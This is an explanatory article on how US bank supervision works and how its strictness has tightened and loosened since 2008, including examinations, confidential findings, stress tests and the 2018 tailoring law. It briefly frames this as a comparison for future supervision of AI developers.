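# How US bank supervision has tightened and loosened since 2008, and whether supervision of AI developers could stay stable

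## What do bank supervisors do, and how can they press harder or softer under the same law?

In US bank supervision, government officials continually examine individual banks, mostly in confidence, judge each bank's condition, and tell it what to fix. Regulation, by contrast, means writing general rules, such as how much capital a bank of a given size must hold. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors have pressed banks harder in some years and more gently in others, and several of those shifts came without any new statute. Governments that supervised developers of advanced AI in the same way would have to account for similar shifts.

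If telling a bank to fix a problem has failed or does not seem enough, the supervisor may turn to enforcement by seeking a written agreement, issuing a cease-and-desist order or imposing a fine. *Why is bank enforcement declining?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, compares regulations to laws, supervisors to the police, and enforcement actions to tickets and arrests. Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, prefers to compare the supervisor to a fire warden. A fire warden can object to a hazard before anyone has broken a rule, and so can US bank supervisors. Much of their discretion comes from the words "unsafe or unsound practice" in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets them act against such a practice as well as against a violation of law.

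### Who examines which banks

Three federal agencies supervise US banks, often alongside state banking departments. *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how they divide the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines banks with a national charter and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) examines state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as bank holding companies and the US operations of foreign banks. Most insured state-chartered banks have not joined, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines those. In March 2024 the FDIC supervised about 2,900 institutions, the OCC about 940 and the Fed about 700, not counting holding companies.

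A big banking group therefore usually has two federal supervisors, the OCC for the national bank and the Fed for the parent company. Banking assets are concentrated in a few firms. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, eight giant firms held $16.7 trillion at the end of 2025, about half of all assets under Fed supervision, while 3,316 community banking organisations held $3.1 trillion in total.

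### One examination, from start to finish

The law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for most banks that are in good condition and have less than $3 billion in assets. At a small bank, a team typically examines the whole business in one visit. At a large bank, a dedicated team, sometimes with desks inside the bank, examines one subject after another through the year, sends a letter after each, and combines the results in an annual report.

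An examination begins with scoping, when the team decides what to examine and how deeply, given the bank's size and risks. In the fieldwork that follows, examiners read files, test controls and question managers. They may also include a large bank in a horizontal review, which covers the same subject, such as liquidity, at several banks at once.

Colleagues then vet the examiners' draft conclusions. At the OCC, vetting can involve deputy comptrollers, specialists and lawyers, and large-bank examiners must record why any proposed finding was left out of the final letter. The FDIC had no such formal step for large banks at the time of GAO's review, and examiners at two banks complained that managers had changed conclusions without consulting them.

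At the exit meeting, examiners tell the bank's management what they intend to criticise, and a written report follows. The Fed expects to send it to a large bank within 60 days of the examination's close, but at the one large institution whose letters GAO checked, only 89 of 160 met the deadline.

The report contains the findings. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a confidential written finding that the bank must correct within a stated time. The Fed also has a more urgent form, the matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* prescribes the wording for both. An MRA says the board of directors "is required to" act, and an MRIA says it "is required to immediately" act. A supervisory observation is a comment that the bank need not act on. The labels vary by agency. The OCC uses MRA for both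 minor and serious concerns, while the FDIC uses the terms "supervisory recommendations" and, for more serious problems, "matters requiring board attention."

Examiners at all three agencies also rate banks using CAMELS, which scores capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They then assign a composite rating on the same scale, deciding how much each component counts rather than averaging the six. The Fed has a separate large financial institution (LFI) rating for holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets, with components for capital, for liquidity, and for governance and controls. A firm whose LFI ratings are high enough is considered "well managed", which leaves it free to expand into new business.

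The bank must then send a written plan with dates, make the repairs and submit evidence, and someone verifies the repairs before supervisors close the finding. This can take years. GAO examined all 6,775 concerns that the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023 and estimated that 72% closed within two years, while 12% stayed open for more than four. Supervisors cause some of the delay. In *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), the Fed's inspector general examined six findings from horizontal reviews. Staff closed five of them several months after the banks submitted their evidence, because nobody finished checking it until the next annual review.

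If the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors can escalate by turning an MRA into an MRIA, lowering a rating, or moving to enforcement, which starts with informal steps such as a memorandum of understanding. One community bank in GAO's sample went through nearly the whole sequence. In an annual report, the OCC criticised the bank's risk assessments and its management of credit risk. About three months later, examiners returned to review its financial technology business, found two violations of law, and took an informal action that required the bank to submit a safety plan. In the next annual report, the OCC found that the bank had not complied with its plan and was still growing the same business aggressively, so the OCC took formal action.

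### Why most of it is secret

The public would have known nothing until that last step. Ratings, findings, examination reports and the letters about them are confidential supervisory information, which legally belongs to the agency. A bank generally may not publish its own rating, even a good one. The usual defence of this secrecy is that depositors who learned of a poor rating might rush to withdraw their money, causing a bank with fixable problems to fail. Supervisors also expect bankers to answer more frankly if they know that rivals and litigants will not read their answers.

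Because supervisory findings are confidential, outsiders can rarely tell whether supervisors are doing their job, or when they have changed how they do it. In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing its outstanding findings to see which it should drop. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026) reported the review, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, confirmed it eight days later in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). Which banks had findings dropped, and what the findings concerned, remains confidential.

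### What can change without a new law

Almost every step of an examination depends on judgement, and the head of an agency can steer that judgement by memo. Seven things mostly determine how strict supervision is: who holds the top posts, how many examiners there are, what they look at, how much evidence they need for a finding, how ratings weigh one weakness against another, how quickly problems are escalated, and when a finding may be closed.

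The rest depends on who is appointed to run supervision. Bowman was confirmed as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, and staff had her priorities by 6 August (American Banker, *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*). On 29 October, the acting heads of the Fed's supervision division told examiners to note "the significant shift in direction" and not to assume that past practices should continue (Aiken and Williams 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). The only statute their memo cites dates from 1999. The head of supervision can also change the reporting structure. In October 2026, the Fed was reorganising supervision into five regions that follow state lines (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

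Staff numbers change more slowly, at least when they rise. In a memo seen by Banking Dive, Bowman planned to shrink the Fed's supervision and regulation division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, mostly through departures and voluntary separation. Michael Barr, her predecessor and still a Fed governor at the time, objected that the cuts would make it harder to act quickly. He said that building up the capacity had taken nearly a decade, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

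Instructions about what to examine can change quickly. Bowman has asked examiners to spend less effort on whether a bank has documented its processes and more on what could make its strategy fail. The October 2025 memo also restricted horizontal reviews, and told Fed staff not to examine a holding company's subsidiary bank themselves unless it was "impossible" to rely on the bank's primary supervisor. Six months later, the *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) relaxed that condition to "not reasonably possible". This wording determines whether a second team of examiners looks at the bank, and it was changed without a vote in Congress or a public comment period.

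Supervisors can also adjust how much proof a finding needs. The Federal Reserve's 2008 guidance, *Standard Terminology for Communication of Examination/Inspection Findings*, allowed an MRIA to rest on a matter with the "potential to pose significant risk" to a bank, and the 2013 version kept the phrase. Examiners can read "potential" broadly or narrowly. For findings based on safety and soundness, the 2026 memo instead calls for a significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or actual harm.

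Supervisors can also change the consequences of a criticism by changing its category. The Federal Reserve's 2013 letter to examiners and banks abolished the category of observations, so an examiner who expected a bank to act had to issue an MRA or MRIA. The 2025 memo brought observations back, so an examiner can now record a modest weakness as an observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

A bank's rating depends partly on how examiners weight its components. The CAMELS composite is not an average, so an examiner can choose whether a poor management score pulls down the rating of a bank with plenty of capital. Both Fed memos say that management should count for no more than the other components. The Fed went further for the largest firms, revising the LFI framework, including its definition of "well managed", effective January 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report*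 (2026) adds that the council through which the banking agencies coordinate has proposed changes to CAMELS.

Under the same statute, the agencies have escalated at different speeds. OCC policy is to present a proposed enforcement action, where possible, within 180 days of the start of the examination that prompted it, and a composite rating of 3 will probably lead to a formal action. At the Fed, a 3 generally leads to an informal action, and the procedures set no deadline for complicated cases when GAO reviewed them. After downgrading one large institution in June 2022, the Fed took about ten months to issue even an informal action. GAO's earlier *Bank Supervision* report (March 2024) concluded that the Fed's procedures were often unclear, and that this may have delayed action against Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023.

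Supervisors can also vary how much proof they require before closing a finding. At the time of GAO's review, OCC examiners kept a finding open until they had validated that the repair would last. Since October 2025, Fed staff may no longer wait for that. They have instructions to close a finding promptly once the bank has fixed the deficiency, and to rely on the bank's internal auditors for confirmation where those auditors are good enough. If the problem comes back, examiners can issue a new finding. This should end the delays that the inspector general described, but it relies heavily on the auditors, and a Fed official told the inspector general's team that supervisors review an audit function's effectiveness roughly once every three years.

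### What an outsider can measure

Formal enforcement actions are the best public record of supervision, since the agencies publish them bank by bank, but they cover only the problems that supervisors judged serious enough for formal action. A fall in the number may mean that banks behave better, that examiners find less, or that supervisors settle more in private, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. Brookings counts 6,182 banks at the end of 2015 and 4,336 ten years later, so a constant number of actions over that period would mean more actions per bank. Escalation is also slow, so this year's actions may reflect the decisions of officials who have since left.

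The Fed also publishes totals of outstanding findings. At the end of 2025 there were 457 at the 41 largest domestic and foreign firms, about eleven each, and 1,007 at community banking organisations, roughly one for every three. Unlike enforcement data, these totals reflect the confidential part of supervision. But a trivial finding counts the same as a dangerous one, and the total depends on how readily supervisors close findings as well as on how many they open. After the review that began in February 2026, the Fed closed some findings and downgraded others to observations, which are not counted, so a bank's total could have fallen that spring without any change in its weaknesses.

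Aggregate ratings have the same defect, but more severely. The share of large firms that the Fed considered well managed rose between 31 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, and the Fed attributes the rise to the new definition. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* makes the same connection. The ratings from those two dates are therefore based on different tests. The published shares also don't show which firms failed, or on what.

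Staffing figures are hard to interpret, even though staff are easy to count. The planned cut from 500 to 350 covers the Fed's division in Washington, but the teams that examine banks day to day work for the regional Reserve Banks. Headcount also doesn't show how experienced the remaining examiners are or what they have been told to pursue.

None of these series shows exactly when a change of approach began or ended, so the periods below are approximate. Before 2017 no one had been confirmed as the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, and Daniel Tarullo, a Fed governor, did the job in practice. The current officials are those who submitted statements to Congress on 1 December 2026, as Donovan (2026) reported in *The failure none of the regulators mentioned*.

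| Period | General direction | Fed lead on supervision | Head of the OCC | Chair of the FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | Tightening after the crisis | Daniel Tarullo (in practice) | John Dugan, John Walsh (acting), Thomas Curry | Sheila Bair, Martin Gruenberg |
| 2017–2021 | Tailoring: lighter treatment for smaller or less risky banks | Randal Quarles | Mainly Joseph Otting | Martin Gruenberg, then Jelena McWilliams from 2018 |
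| 2022–2024 | Calls for more forceful supervision, especially after the failures of March 2023 | Michael Barr | Michael Hsu (acting) | Martin Gruenberg |
| 2025–December 2026 | Focus on material financial risk; end of reputational risk as a ground for criticism | Michelle Bowman | Rodney Hood (acting), then Jonathan Gould | Travis Hill |

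## How did supervision tighten after the 2008 crisis?

In early 2009, GAO concluded that examiners had found many of the weaknesses in large banks before the 2008 crisis but had done little about them. It based this on examination files from 2006 to 2008 for a small number of large institutions. Orice Williams of GAO testified in *Financial Regulation* (2009) that examiners had noticed that senior managers had no way to see risk across the whole firm, yet some of those firms kept satisfactory assessments until the crisis arrived. In at least one case, examiners knew that a bank had not tested the assumptions behind its risk models and let it keep using them. In 2006 the Fed reviewed how large banks tested themselves against bad outcomes and found that none had tried a scenario severe enough to make it insolvent.

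Supervisors told GAO that they had held back because the banks were financially strong and their managers had presented plans for change. Either reason might be sensible at a single bank, but during a boom, when most banks look strong, these reasons left supervisors little room to act before losses appeared.

In late spring 2009 Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to spend the summer with eight senior vice presidents reviewing what the New York Fed had missed. The report was confidential, and became public only because the commission investigating the crisis subpoenaed it and put it online. Beim later summarised it for the Senate in *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014). He said that officers deferred too much to their superiors, and that the whole organisation deferred too much to the banks. Staff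 feared speaking up, and supervisors were less aggressive in looking for problems and in pursuing the ones they found.

Beim found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He blamed the incentives of individual examiners. Agreeing with the boss helps an examiner's career, and a mid-career examiner may hope for a better-paid job at a bank. Examiners also depend on bankers to explain what the banks are doing. Around 1980, when Beim was building a business in swaps (a kind of derivative) at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed sent a team to ask him how swaps worked. After several hours the team still understood only the basics, and he thought bankers would explain even less to a hostile examiner.

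Beim recommended hiring independent-minded people, giving junior officers more responsibility, and rewarding disagreement. The reforms that followed relied more on new tests, standards and committees, and some moved authority to Washington, which he thought was a mistake.

### The 2009 stress test

Regulators introduced the first new supervisory tool during the crisis. From late February to early May 2009, more than 150 examiners and analysts from the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC estimated how much the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose if the recession was worse than expected. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, explained the method in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

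Each firm estimated its own losses and earnings under two scenarios, one matching the consensus forecast and one more severe. Examiners questioned managers about the estimates and corrected them, then adjusted them using other firms' results and their own judgement. They also checked the figures against statistical models that treated every firm alike. Finally, they calculated how much capital each firm needed to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets and a broader measure of capital of at least 6%. Common equity is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

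In the severe scenario, the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them needed a combined $185 billion in additional capital. They had already covered $110 billion of that through capital raised or committed and better-than-expected earnings. They had 30 days to write a plan for raising the rest and six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to supply capital if private investors would not.

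Supervisors looked at all the main portfolios of 19 firms together, rather than one subject at one bank, so they could see when a bank expected to lose much less than its rivals on similar loans. They also published each firm's results, which they do not do with ratings.

Banks rebuilt their capital after the crisis. Among the 30 firms in the 2014 stress tests, common equity rose from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 11.6% in late 2013, according to the Federal Reserve (2014). The tests contributed to this increase, but so did stricter international capital standards and the economic recovery.

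### The $50 billion line and the central committee

In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required the Fed to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets. These firms had to undergo stress tests and write resolution plans, which are plans for going through bankruptcy without endangering the financial system or needing a government rescue. The Act let the Fed tailor its standards to individual firms, but the statute set the $50 billion threshold, which put JPMorgan Chase in the same broad class as Zions, a regional bank based in Utah.

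The Fed also reorganised its own work in 2010, creating the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC) to oversee supervision of the firms that posed the greatest risk to financial stability (Federal Reserve, 2018). Until then, the regional Reserve Banks had more say over the largest firms in their districts. The committee brought together staff with different specialities, who compared firms and looked for practices that could hurt several at once. GAO had found that no regulator did this systematically before the crisis.

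In December 2012 the Federal Reserve explained what it now expected of large firms in a letter, *Consolidated Supervision Framework for Large Financial Institutions* (SR 12-17). Supervisors would try to make each firm less likely to fail and to limit the damage if it did. The letter began with capital and liquidity, but much of the rest concerned management. It said the board should set the firm's appetite for risk, internal auditors should be independent enough to influence business decisions, and pay should not encourage excessive risk. Each firm should also have a recovery plan with written triggers, so that managers would know in advance when to start cutting risk or raising money.

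The letter left examiners to decide what counted as "effective" governance or a "robust" process, so a firm could meet every required capital ratio and still fall short of the letter's standards.

### How a bank with enough capital could fail

From 2011, the Fed could enforce its view of good management through the annual Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR). Each large firm submitted a capital plan, including the dividends and share buybacks it planned. The Fed then tested whether the firm could make those payments and still keep common equity above 5% of risk-weighted assets through nine quarters of a hypothetical recession.

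A firm that passed the quantitative test could still receive a "qualitative objection" if the Fed thought the process behind its figures was unreliable. In the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014), only Zions failed the quantitative test. Citigroup, HSBC North America, RBS Citizens and Santander Holdings USA failed because of the quality of their planning. RBS Citizens had a common equity ratio of 9% in the severe scenario, the fifth highest of the 30 firms, but the Fed found weak governance and controls and doubted the firm's methods for estimating losses.

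If the Fed objected to a bank's plan, the bank needed the Fed's permission to make any payments to shareholders. In 2014, the Fed let the five firms continue their existing payments but blocked the increases they had requested. It told them to fix the problems and submit new plans.

When the Fed objected to Citigroup's capital plan, some of the deficiencies it cited were ones supervisors had already told the bank to correct. The Fed said that none of the deficiencies was serious enough alone to justify an objection, but that together they made the plan unreliable. Such objections strengthened ordinary supervision, because a confidential finding that a bank had been slow to fix could contribute to a public rejection and a smaller dividend.

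Several layers of staff reviewed each plan. The Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* (2018) describes the process as it stood by then. One team followed a single firm, while others compared the same practice across firms. They rated the plan in six areas, including governance, internal controls and scenario design. A national committee of senior staff checked that the ratings were consistent, and recommendations then went to the director of supervision. The Fed's governors made the final decision.

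Failures of the Fed's capital review on qualitative grounds became less common. Four of 30 firms failed in 2014 and two of 31 in 2015, when another passed conditionally, according to beSpacific's *Federal Reserve releases results of Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review*. In 2018 the Fed objected to one plan, from Deutsche Bank's US holding company. Three of the four firms that failed in 2014 were new to the review, so some of the decline probably came from firms gaining experience with it. But the Fed had also narrowed the review by 2018, so the counts don't show how much of the decline came from better planning and how much from an easier test.

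### Why supervisors looked beyond losses

Banks often report losses years after making the bad loans. Supervisors hoped to spot trouble sooner by looking for weak controls. During the crisis, some firms could not calculate how much they would lose if a major trading partner failed, or quickly find out where their collateral was and what it was worth. Their capital ratios had not shown these weaknesses.

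The Fed's examples of poor capital planning show what examiners were looking for. At one firm, managers knew that lending standards had slipped in their most important portfolios, but the plan they gave the board did not account for the added risk. Another firm calculated its total losses largely by hand, with few checks, and made fundamental errors. A third based its scenarios on the last crisis, although its business had changed a good deal since then.

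In each case, the documents mattered because the board was using them to decide how much to pay out. Examiners can easily demand and check documentation, but a bank can produce a thick risk policy without taking less risk. GAO's evidence shows that a few institutions had weak controls before the crisis, but not how many banks with similar weaknesses came through safely, so it does not settle how reliably weak controls warn of trouble.

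In *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (2025), Michael Barr lists more forward-looking supervision among the responses to the crisis, and argues that pressure to relax oversight grows as memories of a crisis fade. This may be a particular problem for supervision of controls, because when it works, no loss occurs to show its value, and bankers see mainly the paperwork.

Similarly, the OCC began telling large banks informally about five "heightened expectations" after the crisis, and in 2014 it turned them into enforceable guidelines, as the law firm Simpson Thacher explained in *Simpson Thacher discusses OCC Guidelines for Bank Risk Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014). The guidelines covered banks with $50 billion or more in assets, and some smaller banks that belonged to the same corporate groups or that the OCC considered especially complex or risky.

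The OCC's *Heightened Standards for Large Banks* (2014) divided responsibility for risk among the business units that take it, a risk management function independent of them, and internal audit. Each bank had to state in writing how much risk it would accept. The board had to oversee risk-taking and hold managers to the framework, and at least two directors had to be independent. Banks with $750 billion or more in assets had to comply when the guidelines took effect in November 2014, while those with between $50 billion and $100 billion had 18 months longer. The OCC (2014) changed its draft so that directors would not have to manage the bank, but examiners still had considerable room to interpret what "actively" overseeing risk meant.

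### How a minor point could become an MRA

In June 2013, the Fed abolished observations in its letter SR 13-13, which changed what examiners could do with small problems. Judging by the 2008 letter that SR 13-13 replaced, observations had covered points such as a suggestion that a bank expand its training to prepare for a change in consumer law, which examiners could raise informally.

Under SR 13-13, a Federal Reserve examiner could still mention the training as advice in the body of a report. But if the examiner expected the bank to act, the point became an MRA or MRIA, which went to the board of directors or one of its senior committees and received the follow-up required for a formal finding.

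The Federal Reserve told examiners to consider the number of MRAs and MRIAs when they rated a bank, and a large number could lead to an investigation or enforcement action. This gave banks a reason to spend money on closing an MRA even if the underlying problem was trivial. Examiners who worried about missing the next crisis also had a reason to issue an MRA when in doubt.

The Fed's stated aim was to focus directors on real deficiencies, and some examiners may have responded by dropping minor points. Which effect was larger is hard to tell. The letter changed which problems counted as MRAs, so totals from before and after June 2013 would not be comparable. In October 2014, the OCC revised its own MRA procedures to require banks to correct problems in a timely way and examiners to follow up, as the National Law Review reported in *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) Revises Process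 for Managing* (2014).

### More examiners, but were they bolder?

The New York Fed's supervision group also added the equivalent of 96.5 positions in its 2009 and 2010 budgets, an increase of 18.2%, and filled almost all of them in 2009. Its risk management staff grew by 24.4%. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) warned that hiring this quickly was risky, because people from industry knew the business but needed time to learn to think like supervisors.

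There is less evidence that examiners became more willing to confront banks. In the Fed's own 2015 review of large-bank supervision, more than 95% of the 122 current and former team members interviewed felt able to raise concerns and disagree, as the anonymous bank regulation blog bankregblog recounts in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. But a year later, the Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2016) found reasons why employees still kept their views to themselves. Some feared retaliation in their performance reviews. Others thought that nothing would happen if they spoke, or that they had to be completely certain first.

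Beim had found much the same in 2009. In his 2014 testimony, he said he thought the New York Fed was still too mild with big banks, though he admitted that he knew only what he had read in the press. Bankregblog adds that several large banks repeatedly failed to fix known problems before 2017 and faced major enforcement actions later in the decade. By then, supervisors had more ways to press banks, but they did not always use them quickly.

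### The banks' complaint and the Fed's answer

Banks saw the capital review as an expensive standard that kept rising. They had to pay for staff, models and documents, and a firm could fail without knowing exactly what would have been enough. GAO supported part of this complaint in 2016. It found that the Fed's layers of review helped it treat firms consistently, but that the Fed had not disclosed enough about how it judged plans or why it rejected some of them. The Fed had also failed to update its guidance regularly on what it expected and what other banks were doing, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. ABA Banking Journal, the bankers' own trade magazine, reported the criticism prominently in *GAO Report Finds Flaws in Fed’s Stress Test Frameworks* (2016).

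Another objection was that supervisors were making rules without calling them rules. The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending (loans to companies already heavily in debt) became the best-known example. The three federal bank supervisors wrote that debt above six times a borrower's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. Bankers complained that examiners treated this as a limit. In October 2017 GAO concluded that the guidance was legally a rule, which the agencies should have submitted to Congress. Bankers also objected to pressure to drop lawful but disfavoured customers, a dispute that became associated with the Justice Department's Operation Choke Point.

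The complaint fits some of the new instruments better than others. Congress set the $50 billion threshold, and the Fed's power to reject a capital plan came from a formal regulation. The OCC published its heightened standards as a proposal before making them final. But the most demanding requirements, such as what made a planning process good enough, came from letters and examiners' judgement.

Daniel Tarullo, who then led supervision at the Fed, responded to the charge that the Fed raised its standards every year. He said that many firms had been far below the standard when the reviews began, and that the Fed was giving them "a demanding, but still realistic, glide path" towards it (quoted in American Banker's *Fed Still Sees Flaws in Banks' Capital Planning*). This would explain why expectations rose, but a bank could not plan for a final standard it did not know. The Fed seems to have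 accepted some of the criticism about secrecy. It issued more detailed guidance on capital planning in December 2015, and later published a fuller account of how it assessed plans and what past failures had looked like (Federal Reserve, 2017).

Tarullo never held the title of Vice Chair for Supervision, a post created by Dodd-Frank. President Obama never nominated anyone to it, so the next president could fill it at once.

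The Fed began to ease its capital review while Obama was still in office. In September 2016, more than a month before the presidential election, the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2016) proposed that the Fed stop rejecting the capital plans of large but less complex firms on qualitative grounds. Examiners would still review how those firms planned their capital, but the Fed would no longer block a dividend solely because that process was poor.

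## What did the 2018 tailoring change?

In October 2017 Randal Quarles became the Fed's first Vice Chair for Supervision. Over the next four years, Congress and the agencies lightened the rules for many banks with less than $250 billion in assets. Fed examiners, by their own account, also began gathering more evidence before criticising a bank. The rule changes are easy to follow because officials voted on them in public, but most of the evidence about examiners comes from interviews the Fed held after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

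### A law with votes from both parties

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, often known by its bill number, S. 2155, passed the Senate on 14 March 2018 by 67 votes to 31. All 50 Republicans present voted for it, along with 16 Democrats and Angus King, an independent who sits with them (Congressional Record, 2018). The House passed it by 258 to 159, with 225 Republicans and 33 Democrats in favour and one Republican and 158 Democrats against (ProPublica, *House Vote 216*). About a third of the Democratic side supported the bill in the Senate, compared with about a sixth in the House. President Trump signed it on 24 May.

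Supporters of the 2018 bill talked mostly about small lenders. Just before the Senate vote, one of its negotiators said that community banks and credit unions were struggling to keep up with Washington's demands, and that the real victims were people who could not get a mortgage or a business loan. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, voted for the bill, and his office's one-page summary, *The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief & Consumer Protection Act*, begins with easier mortgage rules for lenders with less than $10 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (2018) describes the broader complaint that some of the changes after the crisis had been an overcorrection.

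Section 401 of the Act, however, dealt with much bigger banks. It raised the asset threshold above which Dodd-Frank required stricter standards from $50 billion to $100 billion on the day Trump signed the Act, and to $250 billion 18 months later. The only stricter standards that still applied to banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets were the requirements for a risk committee and related risk management.

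Congress let the Fed decide whether the stricter standards would apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Regulatory Tailoring for Large Domestic and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2019), a law firm's memo to clients, the Fed could apply any of these standards to one or all of these banks if it found this appropriate for financial stability or for the banks' own safety. It had to do so by order or by a rule with public comment. The 2018 Act also required the Fed to treat large banks differently according to their size and riskiness, which Dodd-Frank had only allowed. But the Act did not specify how light the treatment of a $150 billion bank should be, and the Fed could legally have kept most of the old standards for such a bank.

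### The four categories

The Fed answered in October 2019. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) sorted every bank with $100 billion or more in assets into one of four categories:

- Category I contains the US banks that regulators consider systemically important worldwide, of which there are eight. They kept the strictest standards.
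- Category II is for other banks with at least $700 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in cross-border activity.
- Category III starts at $250 billion in assets. A smaller bank also goes here if it has $75 billion or more in nonbank assets, in short-term wholesale funding (roughly, money borrowed for short periods from large investors and companies) or in commitments and other exposures that do not appear on its balance sheet.
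- Category IV takes the remaining banks with at least $100 billion.

In *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (Federal Register, 2019), the three federal bank supervisors tied their shared capital and liquidity rules to similar measures.

A bank moves up a category when its average over four quarters rises above a threshold, and moves down only after four consecutive quarters below it. Some commenters wanted the Fed to be able to adjust the thresholds case by case, to spare a bank whose activity had risen only temporarily. The Fed refused, saying this would make the system less predictable. As a result, examiners worried about a fast-growing bank also could not simply treat it as a larger one.

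The Fed's governors approved the rules by four to one, and the FDIC's board approved the joint rule by three to one. The dissenters, Lael Brainard at the Fed and Martin Gruenberg at the FDIC, were both Democrats. Brainard objected that the rules went further than the Act required. She saw little benefit to banks or the financial system to justify the added risk, according to Deloitte's *Federal Reserve Board finalized tailoring Prudential Standards for foreign banking organizations*. Gruenberg thought the existing liquidity rules already took account of each bank's size and complexity. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, stressed that the largest firms would keep the toughest requirements.

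The Federal Reserve (2019) estimated that required capital would fall by 0.6% and required liquid assets by 2% across all banks with $100 billion or more. Those averages include the largest banks, whose requirements did not fall, so they are a poor measure of the change for a bank in Category IV.

### What a $150 billion bank no longer had to do

Suppose a US bank holding company has $150 billion in assets, takes deposits and makes ordinary loans, with less than $10 billion in foreign exposure and less than $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding. Before the Act, it would have faced the standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Under the 2019 rules, it would have been in Category IV.

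| Duty | Before the Act | In Category IV |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | A lighter, "modified" version | None |
| The bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Calculation of collateral positions | Weekly | Monthly |
| Buffer of liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Required | Required |
| Detailed liquidity data for the Fed | Monthly | Monthly |
| The Fed's capital stress test | Every year | Every other year |
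| The bank's own capital stress tests under Dodd-Frank | Twice a year | None |
| Capital plan | Every year | Every year |
| Minimum capital ratios | Standard ratios | The same ratios |
| Resolution plan for the holding company | Required | None |

A Category IV bank still had to hold liquid assets, but it had more say over how much to hold. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash that would flow out in a 30-day crisis, using regulators' assumptions about how fast each kind of funding would leave. In its own liquidity stress test, a bank chooses those assumptions, though examiners can challenge them. Category IV banks with less than $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding were exempt from the ratio, so they had no standard formula to check their own estimates against. Those with $50 billion or more had to meet 70% of the full ratio.

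Category IV banks no longer had to run their own stress tests or publish the results. Those tests had to cover risks specific to each bank, whereas the Fed's stress test puts every bank through the same hypothetical recession. Some of the work continued because the banks' annual capital plans still had to cover stressful conditions. The Fed later began using its stress test to set part of each bank's capital requirement, and it recalculates that part only every other year for Category IV banks.

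The change was much larger for a bank of the same size with $10 billion or more in foreign exposure. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, the old rules would have required such a bank to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and the supplementary leverage ratio, an extra limit on borrowing. It would also have had to subtract from its capital any paper losses on securities it classed as available for sale. In Category IV it could leave those losses out. Silicon Valley Bank had crossed the $10 billion line in 2020, so the Fed's review lists more removed requirements than the table above.

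### Guidance stops being a rule in disguise

The other public changes concerned the letters and guidance that examiners relied on. In 2017 Republican senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether the leveraged lending guidance, which warned about debt above six times earnings, was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO (2017) decided that it was, because the guidance was a general statement of policy and the Act covers such statements. The law firm Kramer Levin explained in *What's Next for the Leveraged Lending Guidance* that a rule cannot take effect under the Act until the agency reports it to Congress, which may then vote to overturn it.

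GAO's decision supported the bankers' complaint, because examiners had been using the guidance for four years and Congress had never had the chance to reject it. But GAO did not decide that the figure of six bound any bank.

In September 2018 the agencies said in a joint statement that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. They said examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance, and that guidance would include fewer numerical limits. The Fed made this principle a formal rule in April 2021, three months after President Biden took office and while Quarles was still in his post.

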